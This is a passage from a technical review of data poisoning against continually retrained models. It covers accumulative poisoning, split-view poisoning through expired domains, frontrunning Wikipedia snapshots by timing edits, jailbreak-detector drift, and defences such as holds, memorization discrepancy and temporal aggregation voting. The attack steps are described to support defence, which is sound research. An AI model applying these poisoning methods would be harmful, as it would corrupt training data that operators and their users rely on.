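where L is the average loss and the dot between the two gradients denotes their inner product, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. This is normally the case, so learning from S also reduces the loss on test data. With η = 0.1 and an inner product of 2, for example, the loss falls by 0.2. The attacker looks for parameters at which the test loss has hardly changed but the inner product for one chosen batch is strongly negative. If it is −20, learning from that batch increases the loss by about 2, even if every item in it is honest.

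The attacker designs each preparatory update so that most of it follows the honest gradient, which maintains accuracy, and a small part makes the model more sensitive to the chosen batch.

A release check can catch the collapse in accuracy but not the preparation for it. Suppose an operator releases a model every 100 updates and tests its accuracy each time. The preparation then spans ten releases, all of which pass. The collapse happens in the copy that the operator is training for the next release. If accuracy is still low when training ends, that copy fails the test and users never encounter it. In a learner that updates live, the model in use is already damaged when a monitor first detects the drop.

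Going back one version isn't enough after such an attack, because the previous release is already fragile and the same batch would break it again. Inspecting the last batch doesn't help either, because it contains only honest images. The operator has to return to a version from before the preparation began, but can't identify it from the accuracy scores. This is a reason to keep many old versions rather than just the latest.

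The large drop also required more power than most data suppliers have. It comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices each calculate a model update from their own data and send it to a central server. The attacker could alter these updates directly. An attacker who could only make small changes to the training images did much less damage:

| What the attacker altered | Accuracy before the last update | Accuracy after it |
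|---|---|---|
| One model update, without preparation | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Model updates during the preparation | 82.09% | 27.66% |
| All images in each batch | 77.98% | 65.95% |
| 10% of images in each batch | 81.37% | 75.14% |

At every share of poisoned images that Pang and colleagues tested, the last update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points. The figures for altered images are more relevant than the headline result for a service that collects data but calculates its own updates.

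The attacker also had to know the model's parameters after every update and know in advance what the last batch would contain. An outside attacker would know neither if the operator pooled a week of data, shuffled it and trained a private copy of the model. Batching and infrequent releases should therefore weaken this attack considerably, although the experiments don't test a model trained this way.

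Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, gave partial protection. The collapse to 27.66% accuracy occurred under a loose limit of 10. With the same attack settings, accuracy after the last update was 69.54% under a limit of 1 and 80.98% under a limit of 0.1. But tight limits also slow learning from legitimate data, much as a low learning rate does.

### Comparing the current model with an earlier one

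Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, use old versions of a model to detect the preparation. Their method gives each incoming item x to both the current model and an earlier one, and measures how much the outputs differ:

D( f(x; θₜ₋ₖ), f(x; θₜ) )

Here f(x; θ) is the set of probabilities that a model with parameters θ assigns to the possible labels, and k is how far back the earlier version is. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. Zhu and colleagues call the result the Memorization Discrepancy.

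The idea is that the attacker designs each poisoned item for the current model, so an older model tends to respond to it differently. On CIFAR10, the average discrepancy for two types of network was as follows, with k in epochs, or full passes through the training data:

| Epochs back | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poisoned | VGG11, clean | VGG11, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
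| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

Comparing an updated model with a recent version is of little use. For VGG11, poisoned items had a lower average discrepancy than clean ones at both 4 and 20 epochs. An operator who keeps only last week's model might therefore miss the poisoning, and must find the right interval for each network by experiment.

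When the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the method doesn't discard the item. It alters the item in small steps so that the current model fits it better, and stops once the discrepancy is below the threshold or the method reaches a maximum number of steps. The model then learns from the corrected version. Zhu and colleagues compared this with gradient clipping and with adversarial training, which here means applying similar corrections to every item. Final accuracy on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes, was as follows:

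| Defence | CIFAR10, attacked | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR100, attacked | CIFAR100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 84.4% | 32.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient clipping | 75.1% | 86.2% | 43.8% | 60.2% |
| Adversarial training | 75.3% | 77.2% | 44.4% | 49.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 77.3% | 84.7% | 45.4% | 55.0% |

The new method did best under attack, but only by one or two points. Gradient clipping gave most of the same protection, did better on clean data in both collections, and took about a thirteenth of the training time per batch on CIFAR10. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, all three defences ended with accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8%, against 70.4% with no defence.

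The attack was also less well hidden than in Pang and colleagues' work. On CIFAR10, the undefended model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during the preparation alone, and an ordinary accuracy test before release would have caught that drop.

Lowering the threshold blocked more poisoned items but reduced accuracy. With a high threshold, 87.5% of poisoned items got past the defence and accuracy was 87.1%. With a low one, 12.5% got past and accuracy was 80.8%.

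Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and tries to keep the discrepancy low. As they tightened this constraint, the drop caused by the last batch shrank from 30 points to 5, which suggests that avoiding detection weakens the attack. However, they measured the drop on an undefended model, so the test doesn't show how many of the constrained items the method would have missed.

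The method is practical for a service that releases models at intervals, because the earlier versions already exist. It is a form of sanitisation, but it depends on that archive of separate releases. Drift is likely to cause false alarms, because if the current model has correctly learned about a new type of message and the old one has not, the two will also disagree on honest examples of it.

### Harm confined to a few inputs

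Tests of overall accuracy often miss an attack that makes the model fail only on particular inputs. Pang and colleagues note that a backdoor attack can do this without affecting performance on clean test data. The attacker does not need to proceed slowly, because even the finished attack hardly changes the score.

Suppose an attacker wants a spam filter to block a competitor's bids, which make up one in 10,000 messages. A random test set of 5,000 messages has a 61% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one and the filter blocks it, accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points, far too little for the model to fail a check that allows a one-point loss.

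A dark launch covers more messages but has a similar problem. In a million messages, the candidate would wrongly block about 100 bids. If the two versions disagree on 20,000 messages, reviewers who read 200 of those can expect to find one such bid, and they may take it for an ordinary mistake.

An operator can add tests for targets an attacker is likely to choose, such as mail from important business partners, and can report accuracy separately for each sender or topic. These measures protect only the targets that somebody thought of. Nelson and colleagues' test of each email's effect failed against a focused attack for the same reason. If a backdoor responds to a phrase that only the attacker uses, neither past traffic nor a dark launch will include an example until the attacker sends one.

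## Holding data back and voting across time periods

Holding data back gives basic protection even against poison that no person or test recognises, because the hold depends only on when an item arrived. Filters and release checks cannot stop such poison.

### Measuring an attack by its dates

Most of the guarantees described so far assume a limit on the number or share of poisoned items. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that defenders often can't rely on such a limit. Existing defences may tolerate only a small share of poison, in some cases 0.1% of the dataset or less. One person can pose as many users, and someone who can post one poisoned page can usually post a thousand. But an attacker who starts today can't have contributed to data collected last year.

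Wang and Feizi therefore give every item a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. They then measure an attack in whole periods, such as weeks or months:

earliness = (last period of data collection) − (period of the earliest poisoned item) + 1

duration = (period of the latest poisoned item) − (period of the earliest poisoned item) + 1

Suppose an attacker sends poison in June, July and August, and the operator collects data until the end of December. The attack has an earliness of seven months and a duration of three. If the operator instead collects until the end of March, the earliness rises to ten months and the duration stays at three. Pauses don't reset either figure, so an attack with one poisoned item in January and another in December has a duration of twelve months.

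Under both definitions, the attacker may insert any number of items and remove any number of honest ones during the attack. The only restriction is that every inserted or removed item must have a birth date between the start and end of the attack. The attacker still has some control over dates, for example by choosing when to send an item, or by blocking an honest upload and resubmitting it later.

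### When the dates are wrong

The assumption about dates is reasonable if the operator's own server records when each item arrives. It is weaker if the date comes from someone else, because a website's owner can put any publication date on a page.

A date can also be genuine but belong to different content. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe such an attack, which they call split-view poisoning. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve new images from the old addresses. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets. In their tests, replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images made a model misclassify a chosen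 image 60% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

An operator who dates these images by the age of the list would treat an image replaced yesterday as years old. The operator could instead count an image's age from when they first stored its content. Alternatively, the list's publisher could include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so that users can discard any image that doesn't match. Checking hashes stops the attack but also discards many harmless images that somebody has resized or re-encoded. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found 2.9 million still online in 2023, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

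User feedback can also pair an old message with a new label, as when someone votes "not spam" today on a message from March. The operator should date the pair by its label. Otherwise, attackers could get new labels past any holding period by attaching them to old messages.

The assumption that an attacker cannot change data from before the attack began also covers removals, so it fails if the attacker can get last year's honest posts deleted today. To make it hold, the operator has to train on copies stored when the posts first arrived.

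### What a hold guarantees

If a model learns only from data at least H periods old, an attack that began within the last H periods can't affect it, because every item the attacker has touched is still too recent to be used. This is true for any learner and any amount of poison, however much the attacker knows about the model. In the earlier example of a service with a three-day hold and Monday releases, an attack can't affect the live model until at least three days and eight hours after it begins.

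The guarantee fails if fresh data can reach the model by another route. If the operator uses yesterday's user reports to refit a filter or to choose between two candidate models, an attack that began yesterday can influence the release. Decisions about the held data carry the same risk. If the operator drops any held item that several users complain about, attackers can remove honest items by complaining about them.

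The protection is also temporary, so the lasting benefit comes from what the operator learns while the data is held. A customer may dispute a payment that the system had recorded as legitimate, which corrects the label. A mail provider may discover that bots control certain accounts, like those Ramachandran and colleagues studied, and discard all their recent votes. At this stage the operator can remove an item by deleting it from storage, without having to restore an older model and retrain it.

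The value of a hold therefore depends on how quickly reviewers notice bad data. If they find half of it within the holding period, the other half reaches the model. A longer hold that lets them find 90% cuts the share that reaches the model to 10%, a fifth as much.

### Edits timed for Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, which gives a real measure of how quickly people notice bad data. Many language models train on Wikipedia's text, and developers use published snapshots because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. If a snapshot copies a page before volunteers undo a malicious edit, the malicious text stays in the snapshot even after they repair the page. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this gap frontrunning. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), joint government guidance on AI data security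 from May 2025 lists frontrunning among the risks to training data.

At the time of the research, snapshots of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day to complete. Several processes worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when they would reach each article:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time they copied the article last time − start of the last snapshot)

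Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, published the snapshot start times. The attacker could estimate when an article was last copied by checking which edits were in the previous snapshot. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes, though the true copying times were themselves uncertain by roughly another 30 minutes. About 32% of the reversions in the study took more than an hour, so a well-timed edit had a fair chance of surviving until the snapshot.

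Carlini and colleagues estimate that attackers could have placed malicious text in 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest time the article could have been copied and was still there at the latest possible time. In the other languages they examined, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and it exceeded the English figure in 22 of 35. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. The researchers made no edits, and expect that bans and limits on editing would prevent attacks on such a scale. But attackers may need to poison far less, since earlier attacks on models trained on web data often succeeded with 0.01% of the data.

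One remedy is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who doesn't know when an article will be copied has to keep the malicious edit in place for the whole snapshot to be sure it is included. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to undo an edit, random ordering protects about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. It protects fewer if the attacker uses many accounts to restore the edit each time it is undone.

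The other remedy is to hold back each snapshot before publishing it. Wikipedia would copy each article, wait, apply any reversions that trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then publish the snapshot. Extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only reversions by trusted moderators would be applied, because attackers could otherwise use the wait to remove legitimate text.

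These percentages leave out edits that nobody ever undid. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or make changes that look valid to people but affect a model. Some corrections also come very late. In May 2026 a Wikimedia engineer, xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 467 million edits across all of Wikimedia's sites that someone had later undone by restoring an earlier version of the page:

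| Time since the edit | Share already undone |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

These figures probably make vandalism look more persistent than it is, because they include every kind of reverted edit. On the Estonian Wiktionary, for example, over 99% of 358,500 reverted edits were undone in a later month than they were made, which looks more like bulk maintenance than a response to vandals. The general pattern is still relevant to setting a hold, because a short wait catches the errors that people notice quickly, and each further gain takes a much longer wait. The section "What waiting costs when the world changes" discusses how long to wait.

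The Wikimedia Foundation has since reduced the number of snapshots. Its *Wikimedia Downloads* page describes them as monthly and recommends a newer export system in place of the older files. Fewer snapshots give attackers fewer opportunities, but each poisoned snapshot remains the latest one for longer, and a monthly schedule is no harder to predict than a twice-monthly one.

Any service that trains on a known schedule without holding data back is open to the same last-minute poisoning. With a hold, the attacker can still submit poisoned data just before the cutoff, but that data must then stay in storage for the whole holding period without being removed.

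### One model per period

Once a hold has expired, it makes no difference whether the attack lasted a week or a year. Wang and Feizi propose a defence that also limits the later effect of short attacks, which they call temporal aggregation:

1. At the end of each period, the operator trains a new model on data from the last n periods only.
2. To classify an item, the latest k models each vote for a label.
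3. The label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to whichever label comes first in a fixed list.

The operator trains only one model per period but has to run k models for every prediction. With k = 24, each prediction takes about 24 times as much computation as with a single model of the same size.

Poison from one period reaches only the few models trained on that period's data. Suppose k = 5 and period 10 has just ended, so models 6 to 10 vote. Each model is trained on data from its own period if n = 1, and also on data from the previous period if n = 2.

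| Poisoned periods | Models affected, n = 1 | Models affected, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 8, 9, 10 | 8, 9, 10 |
| 8 and 9 | 8, 9 | 8, 9, 10 |

If all five models would agree without an attack, an attacker who controls two of them loses by three votes to two, but one who controls three can win. For n = 1, the vote therefore withstands an attack that began two periods ago, in period 9, but not one that began three periods ago and has continued since.

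For n = 2, an attack that lasts two periods can also succeed, though not immediately. When it ends in period 9, it has affected only models 8 and 9. Model 10 then learns from both clean data and the poisoned data of period 9, which gives the attacker a third vote, so the attack is strongest one period after it ends.

### The two theorems

Real votes are rarely unanimous, so Wang and Feizi state the guarantees in terms of how the models voted. Let A be the winning label and B any other label. To test a prediction against attacks with an earliness of up to τ periods, leave out the newest τ models and count the remaining votes. No such attack can change the prediction if, for every B,

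votes for A ≥ votes for B + τ + tie

where "tie" is 1 if B would win a tie against A, and 0 otherwise. The worst an attacker can do is to make all τ of the newest models vote for B, and the condition ensures that A still wins.

An attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models, because the last poisoned period remains in use for another n − 1. These models could be anywhere in the sequence. To test a prediction against such attacks, leave out each possible run of τ + n − 1 models in turn and check that, every time,

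votes for A ≥ votes for B + (τ + n − 1) + tie

With five unanimous models and τ = 2, the earliness condition holds, since 3 ≥ 0 + 2 + 1 even if B wins ties. With τ = 3 it fails, because only two votes remain against a possible three. The duration condition gives the same results when n = 1, but when n = 2 it already fails at τ = 2.

If the models disagree, the prediction's safety depends on which of them is in the minority. Suppose four vote for A and one for B. If the newest model voted for B, the prediction is safe against any attack begun in the last two periods, since the three oldest models all voted for A. If the oldest model voted for B, the same attack could switch the two newest models' votes to B, giving B a majority of three.

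An operator can check both conditions while the service is running, using only the votes. The operator doesn't need to know whether the stored data is clean, because the argument holds whether poisoned data replaces clean data or clean data replaces poisoned data. If the latest two periods are poisoned and the prediction passes the test for τ = 2, clean data from those periods would have produced the same prediction.

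Poisoning the data gradually doesn't help an attacker here, though it helped against the weekly network detector that Rubinstein and colleagues studied. The vote depends on how many periods the attack covers, not on how large each change is. With 24 weekly models and n = 1, a ten-week attack affects at most ten of them.

The earliness guarantee unavoidably delays the model's response to real changes. It must hold even if an attacker replaces all the data from the last τ periods, so a prediction that passes the test can't depend on those periods, even when their data is honest. If 24 one-month models agree on a label, no attack begun in the last 11 months can change the result, but a real change in the world will also take at least 12 months to do so. An 11-month hold on a model that learns from one month of data would give the same protection with about the same delay.

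The vote has two advantages over such a hold. It ignores new data only where the older models clearly agree, so if they are evenly divided, the newest model can decide the result. It also still limits an attack's effect after the attack has ended. With the hold, a model that learns from a single month will eventually learn only from a poisoned month, whereas in the vote, a three-month attack never affects more than three of the 24 models. An operator can also combine the two methods. A hold of H periods then adds H to the earliness that each prediction can withstand and leaves the duration unchanged.

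### A test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost, an American news site, published over 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. The dataset suits the assumption about dates because an attacker might be able to submit a headline but couldn't choose a false publication date. They simulated a service that releases an updated model every month. They used the first 36 months only for training. The headlines from each later month, 91,329 in total, served as test data for models trained on earlier months.

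With n = 1 and k = 24, a sizable share of predictions was provably safe against attacks that had begun 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted 6 to 9 months. The earliness figures are close to the maximum, since even a unanimous vote of 24 models can't withstand an attack that began more than 11 months earlier, or 12 if the winning label also wins ties. The duration figures are lower because the attacker can choose which consecutive models to affect, while an attack with limited earliness can only affect the newest.

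A prediction counted as safe only if it was correct, so the share of safe predictions could not exceed the accuracy of the vote. The task was hard for such simple training sets, and models trained on a single month classified 54.09% of headlines correctly. The calculation assumes, without running an attack, that every affected model votes as the attacker wishes, so real attacks would probably change fewer predictions.

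Training on more months didn't improve accuracy, which was slightly lower with a twelve-month window (53.15%) than with a one-month window. For world news it fell much more, from 59.00% with one month to 25.56% with twelve. Most of HuffPost's categories were in use for only part of the six years, so a long window can contain many headlines from before a category existed in its current form.

On this dataset, a one-month window was therefore better for both accuracy and security. That may not be true of a smaller service. HuffPost published about 2,700 headlines a month, and a service that receives 50 labelled items a month would need longer windows to train a useful model. Each month added to the window shortens the longest attack the vote can withstand by a month.

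### Attackers who react to the votes

Wang and Feizi's voting argument also applies to attackers who react to the model, although they define an attack as poisoning a stored dataset all at once. Bose and colleagues, whose certificates cover adaptive attackers, call this setting the closest to their own but object that its attacker never reacts to the model. In their proofs, Wang and Feizi count the models that learned from poisoned periods and assume that the attacker fully controls those models' votes. The theorems cover every possible set of poisoned items in those periods, including any set an attacker produces by studying each release and changing plans.

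These guarantees assume that the attack leaves all other data unchanged. On a live service, a poisoned model can also change how honest users behave. If attackers distort a recommender in June and July, users may click on what it shows them through October, and those clicks become training data. The attack then affects five months of data, although the attackers were active for only two. The duration guarantee fails, but the earliness guarantee and the simple guarantee from holding data back still apply, because all the distorted clicks date from after the attack began.

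Training methods can cause the same failure. Temporal aggregation trains each model separately on its own window. If the operator instead starts each month's training from the previous month's parameters, as an online learner does, poison from one month can influence every later model, and an attack of any duration could eventually control the majority. Using each month's model to screen the next month's data creates a similar dependence between models.

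An attacker who can react to the models' outputs can also use test queries to choose a target, looking for items on which the models' vote is close. The benchmark measures only how many ordinary headlines are safe. The theorems don't protect a prediction whose majority is too narrow, and one useful prediction of this kind is enough for an attacker.

A more serious limitation is that temporal aggregation allows unlimited poison only for a limited time. Bose and colleagues' certificate covers an attacker who poisons items indefinitely, provided the poisoned fraction stays small. The earliness and duration of such an attack both grow without limit, so before long every model in the vote has learned from some poison and neither theorem applies. If a gang of spammers supplies 1% of a mail provider's reports year after year, temporal aggregation gives no guarantee, and the provider has to rely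 on sanitisation and on what it learns about the gang while the gang's reports are on hold.

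## What waiting costs when the world changes

Every defence that keeps recent data out of a model also excludes honest data. This can cause staleness, which is the error a model makes because its newest training data is old. The amount of staleness depends on drift, meaning change over time in the data or in the true relationship that the model should track. Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, 2026). An operator has little control over drift but can set the hold and the update interval, which determine how much staleness results from it.

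Drift can make old data incomplete or wrong. When a scam about a new concert tour appears, the old data has no examples of it, but the examples it does have are still correct. When ordinary invoices start to include a type of payment link that once indicated fraud, a model trained on the old labels learns to associate those links with fraud, which is now a mistake.

### A simple model of the trade-off

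The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from the literature. A learner estimates a single number that moves steadily at speed v per hour. Each hour r items arrive, and each equals the current true value plus random noise with standard deviation s. The operator collects a batch for D hours, holds it for H hours after it closes, and then releases its average as the new estimate. That estimate stays live for D hours, until the next one replaces it. Three errors arise:

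- **Staleness.** The average of a batch describes the world as it was halfway through collection, D/2 hours before the batch closed. The estimate is therefore H + D/2 hours out of date at release and H + 3D/2 just before its replacement. The mean of the squared delay over that time is (H + D)² + D²/12.
- **Noise.** An average of rD items has a squared error of s²/(rD).
- **Poison.** The attacker's items would shift the estimate by b if nobody removed any. Reviewers find them at a constant rate a, so the remaining shift at the end of the hold is b·e^(−aH).

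The total squared error is

v²[(H + D)² + D²/12] + s²/(rD) + (b·e^(−aH))²

If s = 1, r = 100, D = 1 hour, b = 0.5 and a = 0.1, reviewers find half of the poison in about seven hours. The best hold is then about 14 hours if v = 0.01 and about 4 hours if v = 0.05.

| Speed v | Hold | Staleness | Noise | Poison | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
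| 0.01 | 14 hours | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| 0.05 | None | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| 0.05 | 4 hours | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.112 | 0.185 |
| 0.05 | 14 hours | 0.563 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.588 |

When the target moves slowly, the best hold removes over 80% of the error. When it moves five times as fast, the best hold removes only about 30%, because the error from staleness grows with the square of the speed. If the operator chose a 14-hour hold while the target was slow and the target then speeds up, the error is more than twice what it would be with no hold (last row). Above a speed of about 0.16, any hold increases the total error.

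Finding poison faster helps more than waiting longer. If reviewers work five times as fast (a = 0.5) and v is 0.05, the best hold falls to about 2.6 hours and the total error to 0.06.

The formula overstates the benefit of long holds because it assumes that reviewers keep finding poison at the same rate. On Wikimedia's sites, for example, reversions slowed down. At the pace of the first two days, 94% of the edits that were eventually reverted would have been reverted within a week, but the actual figure was 62%.

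It also treats staleness and poison as unrelated errors, which is appropriate for an attacker who is equally likely to push the estimate forwards or backwards. But spammers who vote "not spam" on their latest campaign want the filter to stay as it was before the campaign began. Their poison therefore pushes the estimate in the same direction as staleness, and the two errors must be added before they are squared. At v = 0.01, the best hold against such an attacker is about 16 hours, which cuts the error from 0.27 to 0.08, but at v = 0.05 no hold reduces the error.

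The model also assumes that the target moves in one direction. If it wandered at random, staleness would grow in proportion to the delay rather than to its square. A second assumption is that the attacker never reacts to the releases, so a longer update interval brings no security in this model. The formula therefore gives some information about holds, but it can't be used to decide how often to release.

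### What delay costs recommenders and advertisers

Worst-case theory estimates that weekly updates add a loss of about 0.14 per round, but real data seldom changes in the worst possible way. Most published measurements come from companies that recommend content or sell advertising. Many report the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random item the user clicked higher than a random item the user ignored. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%.

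*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) found that retraining an ad-click model daily instead of weekly reduced its prediction error by about 1%. Combining two types of model reduced the error by more than 3%, and the paper lists freshness among the factors that have a small effect once a model has the right features. These figures are twelve years old and come from much simpler models than those in use today.

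In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a recommendation system built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They tested different intervals between updates on seven days of ad-click data published by the advertising company Criteo. A model learned from the first five days, then predicted each stretch of the last two before learning from it. A comparison model received no updates during those two days.

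| Interval between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours gave roughly two thirds of the benefit of updating every half hour. Shortening the interval from one hour to half an hour added only 0.02 points, so on this data an operator could update hourly and lose almost no benefit.

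Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the interval should be as short as possible. In a week-long test on live traffic, one of ByteDance's ad models had a 14% to 18% higher AUC with online training than with batch training. That test compared two ways of training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the interval.

The industry treats differences of a tenth of a point as important. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022) write in *On the Factory Floor* that Google's search-ads team considers any accuracy gain above 0.1% significant. Doubling the number of hidden layers in its network brought a gain of 0.13%. The 0.14-point difference between five hours and half an hour in ByteDance's test is about as large, though the comparison is rough because Google uses a slightly different measure.

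Newer figures suggest that waiting does more harm. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models updated every ten minutes with models that were not updated, in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*. Over an hour, the lack of updates reduced average AUC by 0.19% on a dataset from the advertising company Avazu, 1.29% on ByteDance's data and 2.24% on Criteo's. The paper also cites industry reports that an AUC gain of 0.03% to 0.07% can raise revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

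The Criteo result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which two days without updates reduced performance by less than 0.4 points. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues began from a model trained up to the first day, whereas the 2022 test began after five days of training. A model that has seen little data gains from every update, even if the world doesn't change, because it has more to learn from. Experiments that compare an updated model with a frozen one therefore mix the effects of staleness and a shortage of data. A service that has run for years loses very little data to a three-day hold, so the loss in performance should be closer to the effect of staleness alone.

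Because these results vary so widely, operators would do better to measure how much delay hurts predictions on their own data. Google's ad team already scores each model on every new example before the model trains on it. Operators could replay a stored stream in the same way, once with no delay and once with each delay they are considering, and compare the scores. Each run should train on an equally long window of data, so that only the data's age differs, although on the HuffPost headlines, adding older months to the training data didn't improve accuracy.

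### Which parts of a model can wait

Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes how the company shortened the delay between training its recommendation models and using them. In 2021 and 2022, updates took about three to six hours. By 2023 the delay was 10 to 30 minutes, and since 2024 it has been about a minute. Meta reports that fresher models significantly improve engagement, but doesn't say by how much.

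To reach these speeds, the company stopped releasing each model as a whole. Its experiments showed that many recommendation models predict better with a mixture of new and old parameters than with a consistent but older set. Parameters that describe individual items, such as videos, benefit from immediate updates, while those of the shared network can wait tens of minutes without harm. ByteDance sends out user and item parameters every minute but those of the shared network only once a day. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from this.

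This is useful for a defender, because the shared parameters affect every prediction. An operator could apply a hold and a careful release check to them while letting the rest adapt quickly. An attacker could still poison one video's parameters and mislead everyone who sees it, but the damage would spread more slowly to other videos. Neither company reports testing such a split as a defence. The split also weakens the release check, because the live model may combine old and new parts that nobody has tested together.

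Waiting can improve honest data. Myana, Dilipkumar and colleagues (2019), writing about advertising at Twitter, point out that positive labels often arrive after a long and random delay. Suppose 100 people see an advertisement and ten eventually respond, six of them within the first hour. A model that learns after an hour counts the other four as non-responders and estimates a response rate of 6% instead of 10%. A hold therefore does less harm where the true label takes time to emerge, as it does with purchases and disputed payments.

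### More time for new attacks

In security, attackers cause drift on purpose. A filter that learns slowly lets each new attack work for longer, even if nobody tries to poison the filter. In the earlier example, with its three-day hold and Monday releases, the first user reports of a new kind of spam take between three and ten days to reach the live filter, so a weekend campaign is over before those reports can affect the filter.

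Some threats are much shorter-lived than that. Google said in 2025 that the average malicious website exists for less than ten minutes. Until March 2024, Chrome's standard protection relied on a list stored on the user's device, which Google refreshed only every 30 to 60 minutes (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Neowin's *Google changes Safe Browsing for Chrome to include real time protection* reports that Google expected live checks to stop up to 25% more phishing attacks. The list is not a learning model, so the case provides no evidence about retraining, but it suggests that a service that holds back model updates for a long time needs a faster tool alongside the model, such as a blocklist.

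Other threats change slowly enough for a monthly update. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

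They then varied how often they retrained the detector, using either human labels or the detector's own verdicts as labels. When the first detector had only a week of data to learn from, it caught the following shares of jailbreaks, with false alarms on 0.3% of harmless prompts:

| Labels for new data | Weekly retraining | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
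| The detector's own | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

A detector that never retrained caught 95.5%. With reliable labels, updating every two months instead of weekly barely reduced performance. With the detector's own labels, the same change eliminated the entire benefit of retraining, because the prompts it had to label grew less and less like those it had learned from. On this data, an operator who used the extra time to check labels would get better results. However, when the first detector had a month of data, weekly retraining on its own labels worked as well as retraining on human labels.

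Piet and colleagues assume attackers who don't know about the detector, don't adapt to it and don't poison it. The regularly retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two unfamiliar automated attack methods. A detector that trains on its own predictions would label the rest as harmless and train on those wrong labels every week.

An operator can also retrain only when the data changes. Berruz Chungata and colleagues sorted samples of five malware families by date into batches of 50 and compared classifiers that never retrained, retrained on every batch, or retrained only when a statistical test detected drift. Across 400 experiments, retraining only on drift was almost as accurate as retraining on every batch and much more accurate than never retraining. The researchers chose the classifiers' settings using the test samples, so all the accuracies are optimistic.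 They also put each new classifier into use without a delay.

Attackers can influence when a trigger fires, as they can with any schedule that depends on incoming data. They can also change their data so gradually that the test never detects the change. An operator could reduce the first risk by having the trigger start a review instead of a release.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) simulates five cycles of attack and defence, each lasting 20,000 samples. In each cycle, an attacker probes a classifier and then exploits its weaknesses, and the defender has to notice the attack and retrain. After 10,000 samples of exploitation, the attacker realises that the attack no longer works and starts again. If detection and retraining take 1,000 samples, the classifier is out of date for about a tenth of the exploitation phase. If they take 5,000, it is out of date for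 half. A delay that seems tolerable for one attack therefore lets a share of attacks succeed in every cycle.

A hold also delays repairs. Suppose poisoned votes have taught a filter to accept a certain scam. Users notice and report it, but their correct reports wait three days like any other report. The operator can restore an earlier version at once, or delete the poisoned votes and retrain on older data. But if the scam is new, neither step gives the filter any examples of it.

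No published experiment appears to vary a learner's update interval while someone is poisoning it and the world is changing. Piet and colleagues varied the interval without poison. The poisoning experiments described earlier varied the batch size or the age of the attacker's knowledge. Any estimate of the trade-off in a real service is therefore an inference from these separate results.

### A fast learner and a slow one

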